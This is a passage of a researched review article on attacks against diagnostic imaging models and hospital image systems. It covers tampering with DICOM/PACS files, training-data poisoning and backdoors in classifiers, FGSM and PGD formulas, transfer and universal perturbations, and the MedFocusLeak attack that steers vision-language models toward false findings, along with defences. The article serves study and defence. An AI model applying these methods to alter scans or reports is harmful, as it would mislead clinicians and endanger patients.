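# Deep Learning for Medical Imaging Under Attack: Protecting Diagnostic Models and Patient Scans

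## What has to be protected, and from whom?

Medical imaging makes pictures of the body for diagnosis and treatment. It includes X-rays, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and, more loosely, photographs of the retina or skin and magnified images of tissue. Over the past decade, software companies have trained neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, to find signs of disease in these pictures, and hospitals now use them alongside their own specialists. Protecting such a system takes both hospital IT security, which protects the image files and the computers that hold them, and adversarial machine learning, a younger field that studies how people can make a trained model err, corrupt it during training, or extract what it learned about patients.

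The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, publishes a list of those that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on it in September 2026, of which 1,230 fell under radiology. The agency authorised 80 such devices in 2019 and 335 in 2025. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, since the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI terms in published summaries. Authorisation also doesn't show that a device is in use. A peer-reviewed analysis of the list led by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani measured authorisations, not clinical adoption, according to *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), the announcement of the study by his company, GigHz.

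Golshani attributes radiology's lead to the specialty's existing digital images, common file standards, and systems that carry scans to the person who reads them. His study did not test that explanation, though it is plausible. The standards that let developers plug in a model also give attackers a well-documented route to the scans.

### One chest CT, from order to report

Suppose a doctor sends a patient with a persistent cough for a chest CT. The steps that follow are much the same in most hospitals. Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues (2020) built a laboratory replica of a hospital imaging network, then described these steps in *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A clerk registers the patient, the doctor enters an order, and the radiology department's scheduling system books a slot.

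An attack could begin before the patient is scanned. In *CT-GAN*, a study of tampering with CT scans, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker targeting a particular person could bring them to the scanner by adding an appointment to the system or forging an invitation to cancer screening.

The scanner produces a stack of cross-sections, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly the tissue at each point blocks X-rays. A full three-dimensional scan can contain more than 157 million of these values. The scanner saves them in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. A DICOM file holds both the image and patient details such as name, identity number and date of birth. Anyone who copies the file gets all of this, and anyone who can rewrite it can change the image or attach it to another patient.

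A technologist checks the images and sends them to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the hospital server that stores medical images and sends them to viewers and models. An outsider with access to the building can eavesdrop on or interfere with the link between the scanner and the PACS. Mirsky and colleagues did so in a working hospital, using a device they had covertly connected to a CT scanner. The scanner's manufacturer also affects this step, because the scanner is a computer that runs the manufacturer's software.

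For most attackers, the PACS is the most valuable target because nearly every scan passes through it. Cawthra and colleagues rated its common weaknesses and gave the worst rating for both severity and prevalence to missing or trivial login checks, accounts with more access rights than the job requires, and networks without internal barriers. They also assumed that medical devices contain flaws and that fixes may not arrive in time. Some hospitals have left PACS servers reachable from the internet.

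Insiders can tamper with scans without exploiting a security flaw, because changing stored images is a legitimate part of hospital work. Staff reject poor-quality scans, correct misfiled ones, and delete old ones when the retention period ends. An employee with those rights can misuse them, and the hospital could distinguish this from routine work only with a careful log. Suppliers also have access, because PACS vendors often maintain the system remotely and outside radiologists may connect to it to read scans.

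A copy of the scan goes from the PACS to the diagnostic model. For a chest CT, this might be Infervision's InferRead Lung CT.AI, which the FDA authorised in May 2025. A hospital may run a model on its own machines or send scans to a supplier's cloud service, in which case the supplier also handles the patient's data. Either way, the hospital relies on training that it did not see. A hospital that buys tools for several tasks may well end up trusting several companies, since 502 of the 740 companies that Golshani found on the list had only one authorised device.

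The radiologist then opens the scan on a viewing workstation, with the model's marks or score beside it, and writes a report. The report goes back to the PACS and on to the doctor who ordered the scan. Malicious software on the workstation could change what appears on the screen while the stored file stays intact. An alteration made earlier has a wider effect because it carries through every later step. The radiologist unknowingly interprets a false image, and the ordering doctor treats the patient based on the report.

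### What the model computes

The diagnostic model on this path is often a classifier. It takes in pixel values and outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly the image resembles those that doctors labelled as diseased. The network computes this score in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (for example, replacing every negative sum with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. ResNet-50, a common design, has about 25 million weights. Whatever the network has learned about tumours is stored in its weights, not in rules that someone wrote down.

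Training sets the model's weights. The model gives a scan a score p = f(x; θ), where x is the scan's pixels and θ is all the weights together. The developer gathers scans labeled y = 1 for disease and y = 0 for no disease, and chooses a loss, which measures how wrong a score is. The usual loss is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. A diseased scan then has a loss of about 0.1 if its score is 0.9, and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of scans. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. Afterwards the developer normally freezes the weights and picks a threshold above which the software flags a scan.

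In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers: one for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for collapsed lung in chest X-rays and one for melanoma in skin photographs. They started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on labelled public medical images. They tested the X-ray model only on patients held out from training, about 15 per cent of the total.

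This recipe helps attackers in three ways. An attacker only has to push the score across the threshold to flip the answer, which does not require making a healthy lung look diseased to a person. People supply the labels, and even specialists disagree about borderline scans, so a wrong answer on one looks like an honest mistake. Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that nearly all the successful published methods adapted one of a handful of ImageNet networks, which makes it easier for an outsider to build a close copy of a model.

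### Secrecy, integrity, availability

Security engineers classify what can go wrong by whether the victim loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to patient data can see it, including any trace of the training patients that remains in an AI model. Integrity means that scans and models change only when an authorised person changes them for a good reason. Availability means that staff can get the images and the model's results when they need them.

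Hospitals have not given privacy, integrity and availability equal attention. Mirsky and colleagues complained in 2019 that health-care security policy mostly concerned privacy and neglected the other two. A year later, Cawthra and colleagues judged how likely various events were at a hospital that took no countermeasures. They rated insider abuse, stolen logins, copying of data out of the hospital and network disruption "high", and alteration of stored data "moderate". They warned that clinicians might not notice an alteration and might misread the image. These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, but the order seems sensible because stealing or blocking files takes ordinary criminal skills, whereas changing a scan convincingly also takes some medical knowledge.

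*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security and privacy work on health-care AI, found that 43.8 per cent of the studies it reviewed dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often invisibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Only 8.2 per cent dealt with availability. The literature is therefore a poor guide to the attacks a hospital should expect next month, though it is useful for learning what an attacker could do to a model. The harm can also outlast the attack. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) lists loss of trust among the consequences, along with patient harm and disruption of the service.

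### When an attack happens, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard vocabulary for the field, divides attacks on models into those made during training and those made once the model is in use. Attackers can also target the stored files of medical images, and protecting those files is a matter of ordinary computer security.

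In data poisoning, an attacker who controls some of the training data corrupts it. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants a hidden trigger, so that the model works normally until a scan contains a certain mark and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Chang and colleagues cite a team led by Nwadike that put a backdoor into a chest X-ray classifier for several diseases. This kind of attack is demanding because the attacker must reach the training data and later get the mark onto the targeted scans. Tampering is easier for a supplier. Vassilev and colleagues note that whoever provides the model, or trains it for a customer, could alter the weights or training code directly.

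Once a model is in use, an attacker can change its inputs without touching the model itself. Finlayson and colleagues altered retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images so that their own classifiers misjudged them. Other attackers use the model's outputs to work out whether a given person's data helped to train it, which is called membership inference. Chang and colleagues describe an example on models that estimate brain age from MRI scans. Attackers can also target the service itself with inputs that make a model use far more time and power than usual.

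An attacker who gains access to stored scans can copy them, lock them for ransom, or alter them. Mirsky and colleagues altered CT scans, adding lung cancer to some and removing it from others. A forged tumour is visible to radiologists as well as to the model, whereas an adversarial example exploits the model's arithmetic, and a radiologist looking at the same image may notice nothing wrong.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the timing. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can calculate how the score responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model or train a substitute, called a surrogate model, to craft inputs that also fool the real one. Finlayson and colleagues tested both on three medical tasks, computing the image changes from the target classifier's weights for the white-box attack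 and from a separate network for the black-box attack. Both attacks worked on all three tasks. Many real situations fall in between and are called grey-box, for instance when an attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

Chang and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A clinician can usually only submit scans and see the results, so an attack by a clinician would be black-box. A company that runs the model in its cloud has white-box knowledge, and criminals who break in from outside tend to have something in between. White-box experiments therefore show the worst case, which is why Vassilev and colleagues defend their use for testing defences. The results should not be taken as a forecast of what an outside intruder would achieve.

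### Why anyone would bother

Money is the motive researchers name most readily. In a scenario from Mirsky and colleagues, a patient adds a small brain haemorrhage or a spinal fracture to their own scan to claim on a disability policy. A clinic could also steer a model towards diagnoses that justify costlier treatment. Ordinary billing fraud is certainly common. Chang and colleagues mention a US Justice Department case with 193 defendants, including 76 doctors and other medical professionals, and 1.6 billion dollars in actual losses. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before they pay, and drug regulators to accept algorithmic readings of scans as evidence that a treatment works. Either change would give a dishonest clinic or trial sponsor a reason to attack the model.

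Someone who can lie on an invoice gains nothing from altering an image until the payer begins to check images, so the incentive to alter them grows as payers place more trust in the models.

Criminals already lock hospital files and demand payment for the key. Mirsky and colleagues describe a subtler form of extortion, in which the attacker alters a few scans and charges the hospital to learn which ones. The hospital would still have all its images, but could not rely on any of them until it found the altered ones. They also list sabotage of a competitor's research, revenge, terrorism, murder, and the use of a false cancer diagnosis to make a politician withdraw. These are scenarios, not case reports, but they show that an attacker may succeed without causing any wrong treatment, since a frightening scan and months of follow-up can be enough to change what a person does.

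Patients have their own motives for an attack. Chang and colleagues mention hiding a stigmatized condition and moving up a waiting list for surgery. Patients rarely have access to the hospital's systems, but telemedicine lets them supply some of the data themselves.

Other attackers want to obtain information without changing anything. Researchers commonly model a cloud provider as "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the service correctly but studies the data that passes through. An insurer has a financial interest in knowing who is ill but little technical access, so Chang and colleagues think it more likely to work with someone who has that access. The insurer might not even need a scan, because learning that a named customer's images had helped to train a model on cancer patients would reveal the diagnosis.

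## How can an invisible change to a scan reverse a model's diagnosis?

An attacker can reverse a model's diagnosis by changing many pixels slightly, each in the direction that moves the score toward the wrong answer. The changes form no pattern that a person would notice, but their effects on the score add up. To find the direction for each pixel, the attacker uses the same calculation that training uses to adjust the model's weights, but adjusts the pixels instead.

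### The arithmetic of a small push

The effect is easiest to see in a model with only one layer. It multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b to get a raw score z, and converts z into a probability p:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most r, the pixel limit. To raise z as far as possible, the attacker adds r wherever the weight is positive and subtracts r wherever it is negative. Every pixel then pushes the same way, and the total shift is

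Δz = r × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If their values lie between 0 and 1, the average absolute weight is 0.001, and each pixel changes by r = 4/255, or four steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, the raw score can shift by 0.0157 × 50,176 × 0.001, or about 0.79. A healthy scan with a raw score of −0.6 has a 35 per cent chance of disease according to the model. After the change, the raw score is +0.19 and the chance is 55 per cent, so software with a threshold of 50 per cent flags the scan.

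Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel goes up or down by r with equal probability, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is r × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), here about 0.004, or roughly 200 times smaller than the aligned shift. The aligned shift grows with the number of pixels and the random one only with the square root of that number, so the gap widens as images get larger. A model can therefore classify a grainy X-ray correctly and still fail on an altered one that looks clean.

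Real diagnostic networks have many layers, with non-linear steps between them. But a step that replaces negative sums with zero leaves the network linear over short distances, and the attacker only needs short distances. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, trace this explanation to Ian Goodfellow and co-workers, who also introduced the one-step attack that follows from it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

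x_adv = x + r · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

Here L is the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel's value increases, and "sign" keeps only the direction of that change, +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. In the one-layer example, the gradient for pixel i is (p − y)wᵢ. For a healthy scan (y = 0), this has the same sign as the weight, so the formula gives the push described above.

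Over longer distances the network bends, and directions calculated at the original scan go out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ; θ), y)))

The step size is α, and "clip" keeps each pixel within r of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within that limit. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, ran both attacks on a skin cancer classifier with r = 1/255. FGSM cut its accuracy from 88 per cent to 30 per cent, and PGD, with 20 steps, cut it to 0.4 per cent.

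### The first medical results

Finlayson and colleagues attacked their classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma using PGD with 20 steps and r = 0.02. They also tried adversarial patches, which are small, conspicuous pictures that an attacker optimises over a set of training images to work on any image, in any position and at any angle. As a control, they pasted in patches made from real images that the model had classified most confidently. The table shows how many test images each model still classified correctly.

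| Attack | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Guessing between two answers gives about 50 per cent accuracy, so an accuracy of zero means the attack made the model choose the wrong answer every time. Under the white-box PGD attack, the model's average confidence was 100 per cent, higher than on the untouched images, so a hospital could not catch these errors by sending only the model's uncertain cases to a doctor.

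Ma and colleagues asked whether medical models are easier to fool than models for everyday photographs. They trained the same kind of network on the same three tasks and used only white-box attacks, varying r from 0.2/255 to 5/255. A limit of 1/255 brought accuracy below 1 per cent on all three tasks, whereas attacks on ImageNet models often need more than 8/255. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ImageNet attacks had to produce one particular wrong answer out of many, while an attack on a two-way medical classifier only has to produce the other answer. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, given its size.

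They offered two explanations. The first is that medical images are full of fine biological texture, so the areas where a small change affects the score can be much larger than the lesion itself. The second, to which they gave more weight, is that networks designed to tell apart a thousand kinds of everyday object are too complex for a simple medical question. When they plotted the loss around individual images, it rose far more steeply for medical images than for ordinary ones. The plots show that the medical models are sensitive to small changes, but they don't prove that network complexity is the reason.

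In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion that medical models are easy targets. They thought black-box attacks were much more realistic, and in their black-box tests the changes became visible before the attack reached full strength. A change of r = 0.02, about two and a half grey levels out of 255 on their pixel scale of −1 to 1, left a faint but visible pattern on chest X-rays but was almost completely hidden in retinal photographs and tissue images. Papers use different pixel scales, so the same r can mean changes of different sizes. The researchers judged visibility themselves on a sample of images, and said that a blinded study with medical experts would be better.

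Their experiments also included a real-world version of the coin-toss calculation. They measured each model by its AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. A black-box FGSM attack at r = 0.02 lowered the AUC on retinal photographs from 0.86 to 0.44. When they shuffled the same pixel changes into random positions, the AUC was 0.85. On X-rays and tissue images, the shuffled changes had no measurable effect at that strength.

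### Fooling a model the attacker has never seen

Black-box attacks through a surrogate model work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Bortsova and colleagues attribute this to similar decision boundaries, the dividing lines between a model's "healthy" and "diseased" answers. Earlier work had found that the boundaries of separately trained networks tend to lie closer to each other than to the images, so a change that pushes an image across one boundary usually pushes it across the other. Dong and colleagues describe another explanation, by Andrew Ilyas and co-workers, in which networks learn patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label. Two networks trained on similar images would then learn many of the same patterns, so an attacker who disturbs those patterns could fool both networks.

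If similarity matters, shared habits among developers should help the attacker. Bortsova and colleagues tested this on diabetic eye disease, chest X-rays and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using two common network designs, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and others started from random weights.

Pretraining on ImageNet improved the model most on retinal photographs, but it also helped attacks transfer most there. When the target and the surrogate had the same design and both were pretrained, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. When both started from random weights, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44. When the designs differed, the attack left an AUC of 0.24 with pretraining and 0.55 without it. The effect was weaker on X-rays. On tissue images, pretraining did not improve accuracy and made attacks harder to transfer. The researchers'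 explanation is that a network that benefits from ImageNet keeps more of what it learned there, and so resembles other networks that did the same. The results fit this explanation, but three tasks are too few to confirm it.

Earlier medical studies, including that of Finlayson and colleagues, trained the surrogate on the same images as the target, which an outsider often can't do. Bortsova and colleagues therefore trained some surrogates on images from different patients in the same collection, and the attacks became weaker. For networks that started from random weights, the AUC after an attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinal photographs and from 0.41 to 0.67 on tissue. With half as many images for the surrogate, the retinal AUC rose to 0.75. The black-box numbers in the table above are therefore probably close to the best an outsider could achieve.

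Private data, however, protects a hospital less than these figures suggest. When the target model was trained on only about 3,900 retinal photographs, none of which the attacker had seen, the attack still cut the AUC of a pretrained version from 0.88 to 0.13. It barely changed the AUC of a version trained from random weights, but that AUC was only 0.61 to begin with, too low to be useful. A small hospital that builds its own tool will normally start from a public pretrained network because the tool won't work well otherwise, and this also leaves the tool open to attack.

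### Do newer networks resist?

All the networks so far are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and build up from edges to larger shapes. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared the two on microscope slides of cancer. They trained both to tell three types of kidney cancer apart, using slides from 897 patients, and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. Without an attack, the two performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.960 for the convolutional network and 0.958 for the transformer. PGD at r = 0.0015 lowered the convolutional network's AUC to 0.429 and the transformer's to 0.827. On a stomach cancer task, the same attack lowered the convolutional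 network's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000, and the transformer again held up significantly better.

The researchers found that the transformer's gradients were smaller, so each pixel change affected its output less. They concluded that pathology software should use transformers because of their inherent protection. The transformer also had more weights than the convolutional network, so network size, which Ma and colleagues had suggested as a cause, can't by itself explain why medical models are easy to fool.

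The recommendation is based on attacks that made very small changes. In a blinded test, observers began to notice the alterations only at an r of about 0.19 for the convolutional network and 0.13 for the transformer, both more than eighty times the strongest of the three main attack settings. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried r = 0.1 on 450 image tiles, and PGD succeeded on 64 per cent of tiles against the convolutional network and 61 per cent against the transformer. They played down that result because 0.1 is near the threshold of perception, but it is still below the thresholds they measured, so an attacker would have good reason to use it.

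Later work on larger transformers supports this. Pathology groups now build on foundation models, large networks that learn general features from huge numbers of slides and pass them to a small classifier for each task. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern δ that spoils any image it is added to. If g(x) are the features that the foundation model extracts from image x, they searched for the δ that makes g(x + δ) differ most from g(x), on average over many tissue images, without changing any pixel by more than 20 grey levels. During the search, they hid random parts of the input and of the network's internal connections so that the pattern would not depend on the quirks of one model.

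The pattern, made on one foundation model, UNI2-h, also lowered the accuracy of six others when added unchanged to their images. It worked on two convolutional networks too, and on collections of images that were not used to create it. On one of those collections, it reduced the accuracy of the convolutional network KimiaNet from 93 to 47 per cent. The pattern had less effect on images of smooth muscle, which has a very uniform texture, than on those of other tissue.

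If both studies measure pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 20 grey levels is about fifty times the strongest of the three main settings in the 2022 comparison. The two results would then be compatible, with transformers withstanding minute changes and failing under larger ones. Whether changes of 20 levels are invisible is debatable. Wang and colleagues found them almost impossible to see on images of bowel tissue but reported clear visual disturbance on a set of tumour images.

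Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran the broadest recent test of transfer. They tested four medical image collections, seven networks, seven attacks and five values of the limit r, from 2/255 to 32/255, across 3,500 configurations. Transformers were more vulnerable than convolutional networks. Attacks made on one transformer succeeded against another 91 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 82 per cent between different convolutional networks. Raising r from its smallest value to its largest hardly changed either rate. They concluded that the success rate is a poor guide to how large or visible a change is, and that researchers should report image quality alongside it.

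That recommendation is sensible, but the transfer figures are weak evidence. Curl and colleagues loaded networks with ImageNet weights, did not train them on the medical images, and counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the altered image. One of their collections has nine types of tissue, and a network that has never learned to tell them apart would be wrong about 89 per cent of the time without any attack. This may well explain why the rates are so high and why r makes so little difference. In the experiments of Bortsova and colleagues, which used networks trained for the task, a larger r usually did more harm.

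### From a score to a written report

Hospitals and patients can now also show a scan to a vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image. One part of the model turns the image into features, and a language model uses them to write the answer. An attacker who shifts the features can change the answer.

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) built such an attack, MedFocusLeak, which alters only parts of the scan that have no diagnostic value. GPT-4 first writes a false but believable finding for the scan. The program puts this text on a blank white image and refines the text and image together into a target. A segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, marks the region that matters for the diagnosis, and the program selects the ten largest square patches outside it. It then changes the pixels in those patches by up to 16/255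 over 300 steps, as in PGD, until the altered scan's features resemble the target's. The surrogate models are four versions of CLIP, a public model that matches images to captions.

The attack has to keep the vision-language model from relying on the untouched lesion. Such models calculate how much attention, or numerical weight, each part of the image gets as they write. Ghosh and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss,

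L_attn = log(attention on the lesion region) − log(attention on the altered background)

and lowering it moves the weight away from the lesion. Without this term, the attack's score against Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 0.46 to 0.27.

The study tested the attack on 1,000 images and six models. GPT-4 rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each model's findings had moved from those it wrote for the untouched scan. For chest X-rays, the ratings were 0.73 for InternVL and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-VL, both open models, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These ratings are better for comparing attacks than for estimating harm, because they measure how much the findings changed rather than the share of reports that were wrong, and because GPT-4 had also written the false findings. Individual cases show the harm more clearly. In one, a model that had mentioned a possible tumour on a brain MRI described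 the altered scan as normal. The study does not cover the newer models that OpenAI and Google have since released.

MedFocusLeak's changes are more visible than its designers suggest. Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images on a five-point scale, where 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the image was still readable and 5 meant it was indistinguishable from the original. The average was 3.5, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for the two rival attacks they rated. Someone who looked closely would often have noticed something wrong, but a busy radiologist might not look closely at the background, and a patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot might not look at all. Ghosh and colleagues expect the method to work less well on tissue slides, which have little background to alter.

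### What the attacker needs

To add a computed change to the pixels, an attacker must alter the image after the scanner makes it and before the model reads it. An outsider would have to break into the hospital network to do this, but a clinic that submits its own images to an insurer's model only has to edit a file. This is why Finlayson and colleagues worried most about legitimate users of the system.

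The attacks also differ in what the attacker needs. White-box FGSM and PGD require the model's weights. A transfer attack requires a surrogate model and suitable training images, which public collections supply for common diseases. Other attacks require only the target model's outputs for many trial images. One of these, Square, succeeded on 24 per cent of tiles against the convolutional network at r = 0.0015 in tests by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, compared with 50 per cent for PGD. Square took about 32 seconds per tile, compared with 2.5 seconds for PGD, and a hospital that logs requests might notice the large number of them.

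A universal pattern requires the least skill at the moment of attack. The attacker can prepare it months ahead, without seeing the scan, and a small program could add it to every image that passes through. An adversarial patch doesn't require access to files. Finlayson and colleagues imagined an eye doctor sticking one on the lens of the retinal camera so that outside software classifies every patient as diseased. The patch would be clearly visible in every image, so this only works where nobody looks at the photographs.

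### Does the change survive the journey?

Researchers usually add the change to the exact grid of numbers that enters the network, which Bortsova and colleagues state as an assumption. In a hospital, the altered scan may first be stored, compressed, resized or converted to another format, and any of these steps can damage a pattern that depends on thousands of tiny, coordinated changes.

An 8-bit image stores only whole grey levels, each 1/255 of the range from 0 to 1, so saving a file in this format rounds away any change smaller than half a level. The r = 0.0015 in the 2022 tissue study is about 0.4 of a level, and Ma and colleagues reported successful attacks at 0.3/255. Those experiments measure how sensitive a network is, but saving the altered images as 8-bit files would erase the changes. DICOM files for CT and X-ray usually hold 12 bits or more. At 12 bits, a change of 0.0015 spans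 about six levels and would survive unless the software that prepares the scan for the model converts it to 8 bits.

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels out fine noise. An attacker who knows the method can get around this by changing whole blocks of pixels together. Lossless compression, which DICOM supports, preserves every altered pixel, while JPEG and similar methods first discard fine detail, which contains much of the attack pattern. Ghosh and colleagues tested two such obstacles on their altered scans: added random noise, and a defence that compresses and rebuilds the image. The attack's rating fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. The defences weakened the attack but did not eliminate it, though it had started with a fairly large r of 16/255.

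An attacker can also choose a kind of change that is more likely to survive processing on the way to the model. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging*, a survey by Al Nasim, Biswas and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment outside medicine in which many adversarial images still fooled the classifier after changes in viewpoint and lighting. Images made with the one-step FGSM method survived especially well. The survey also cites a team led by Byra that attacked ultrasound earlier in the process, where the machine turns radio-frequency signals into a picture, and cut a liver model's accuracy by 48 per cent. Another team, led by Tian, altered chest X-rays to imitate a bias field, the smooth drift in brightness that poor image acquisition can cause. Their attack transferred between networks better than the standard ones. A smooth drift contains little fine detail for rounding or compression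 to remove, and a radiologist who noticed it would probably blame the equipment.

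## Can a model be made to withstand such changes?

A model can be made partly resistant. Training it on altered scans makes it much harder to fool but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones. Another method, randomised smoothing, comes with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer, though on a medical scan that size is tiny. Detectors that try to spot altered scans and filters that try to clean them have a poor record against attackers who know about them.

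### Training on altered scans

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done as much damage as the pixel limit allows:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_δ L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ r

Here δ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. No program can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD, the multi-step attack described above. The training loop runs as follows:

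1. Take a batch of training scans with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each scan, so that the loss rises as far as it can within r.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered scans, still with the correct labels. Many developers mix in untouched scans.
4. Move to the next batch and attack the new weights afresh.

Training with ten PGD steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The resulting model resists this kind of attack to a degree that tests can measure, but its resistance is not guaranteed because PGD may miss the most damaging change.

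An early experiment on cancer images showed how much retraining on altered images can help. Researchers trained separate classifiers for lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI, then retrained each on batches in which half the images were unchanged and half were altered with projected gradient descent (PGD).

| | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
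| Accuracy on untouched images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy under PGD, r = 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| Largest gain on altered images after retraining | 42.9 points | 35.7 points | 73.2 points |

If those gains came where the original models did worst, the retrained models classified about 69, 59 and 80 per cent of altered images correctly. The protection weakened as the attack grew stronger. Training with a small limit r gave little protection, and a very large one stopped the model from learning at all.

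A model can also overfit to the attack it trained against, so researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran it with r = 4/255 on five medical tasks. The ordinary models scored at most 0.04 per cent, and the adversarially trained ones between 57 and 74 per cent. But the images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and scores would probably be lower on full-size scans, which give an attacker far more pixels to change.

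Some recent designs add randomness to adversarial training. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) presents Robust-MAIL, a network that combines several kinds of medical image. It replaces some of its learned filters with random numbers and adds random noise to its attention calculations, drawing new values each time. Under PGD with r = 4/255, it correctly classified 90.5 per cent of chest X-rays for tuberculosis and 65.6 per cent of skin photographs. Without the random parts, the scores were 2.6 per cent and zero. On mammograms it scored 54.3 per cent, close to chance for a choice between two classes.

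The tests probably overstate Robust-MAIL's strength. The attacker calculated the pixel changes with one set of random filters, and the model then drew another set before it classified the image. A determined attacker would average the calculation over many draws. Dhar and colleagues ran AutoAttack only through a surrogate model, which may explain why it did less damage to the skin model than plain PGD (accuracy was 78.6 per cent under AutoAttack and 65.6 per cent under PGD). Their PGD step size, 10/255, is also more than twice the pixel limit, so every step moves each pixel to one end of its permitted range and the attack can never settle on a value in between. They report accuracy on untouched images for the undefended network, up to 99.8 per cent on skin photographs, but not for Robust-MAIL, so any loss of accuracy from the defence is unknown.

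### A proof, inside a small radius

Randomised smoothing replaces the model's single answer with a vote. The program makes many copies of the scan, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. An attacker's change to the scan shifts the centre of the distribution of noisy copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a small change can flip the answer for a single image, but a small shift barely changes a whole distribution of images.

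Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning answer and that there are only two possible answers. In 2019 Cohen and co-workers proved that the vote cannot change for any alteration shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

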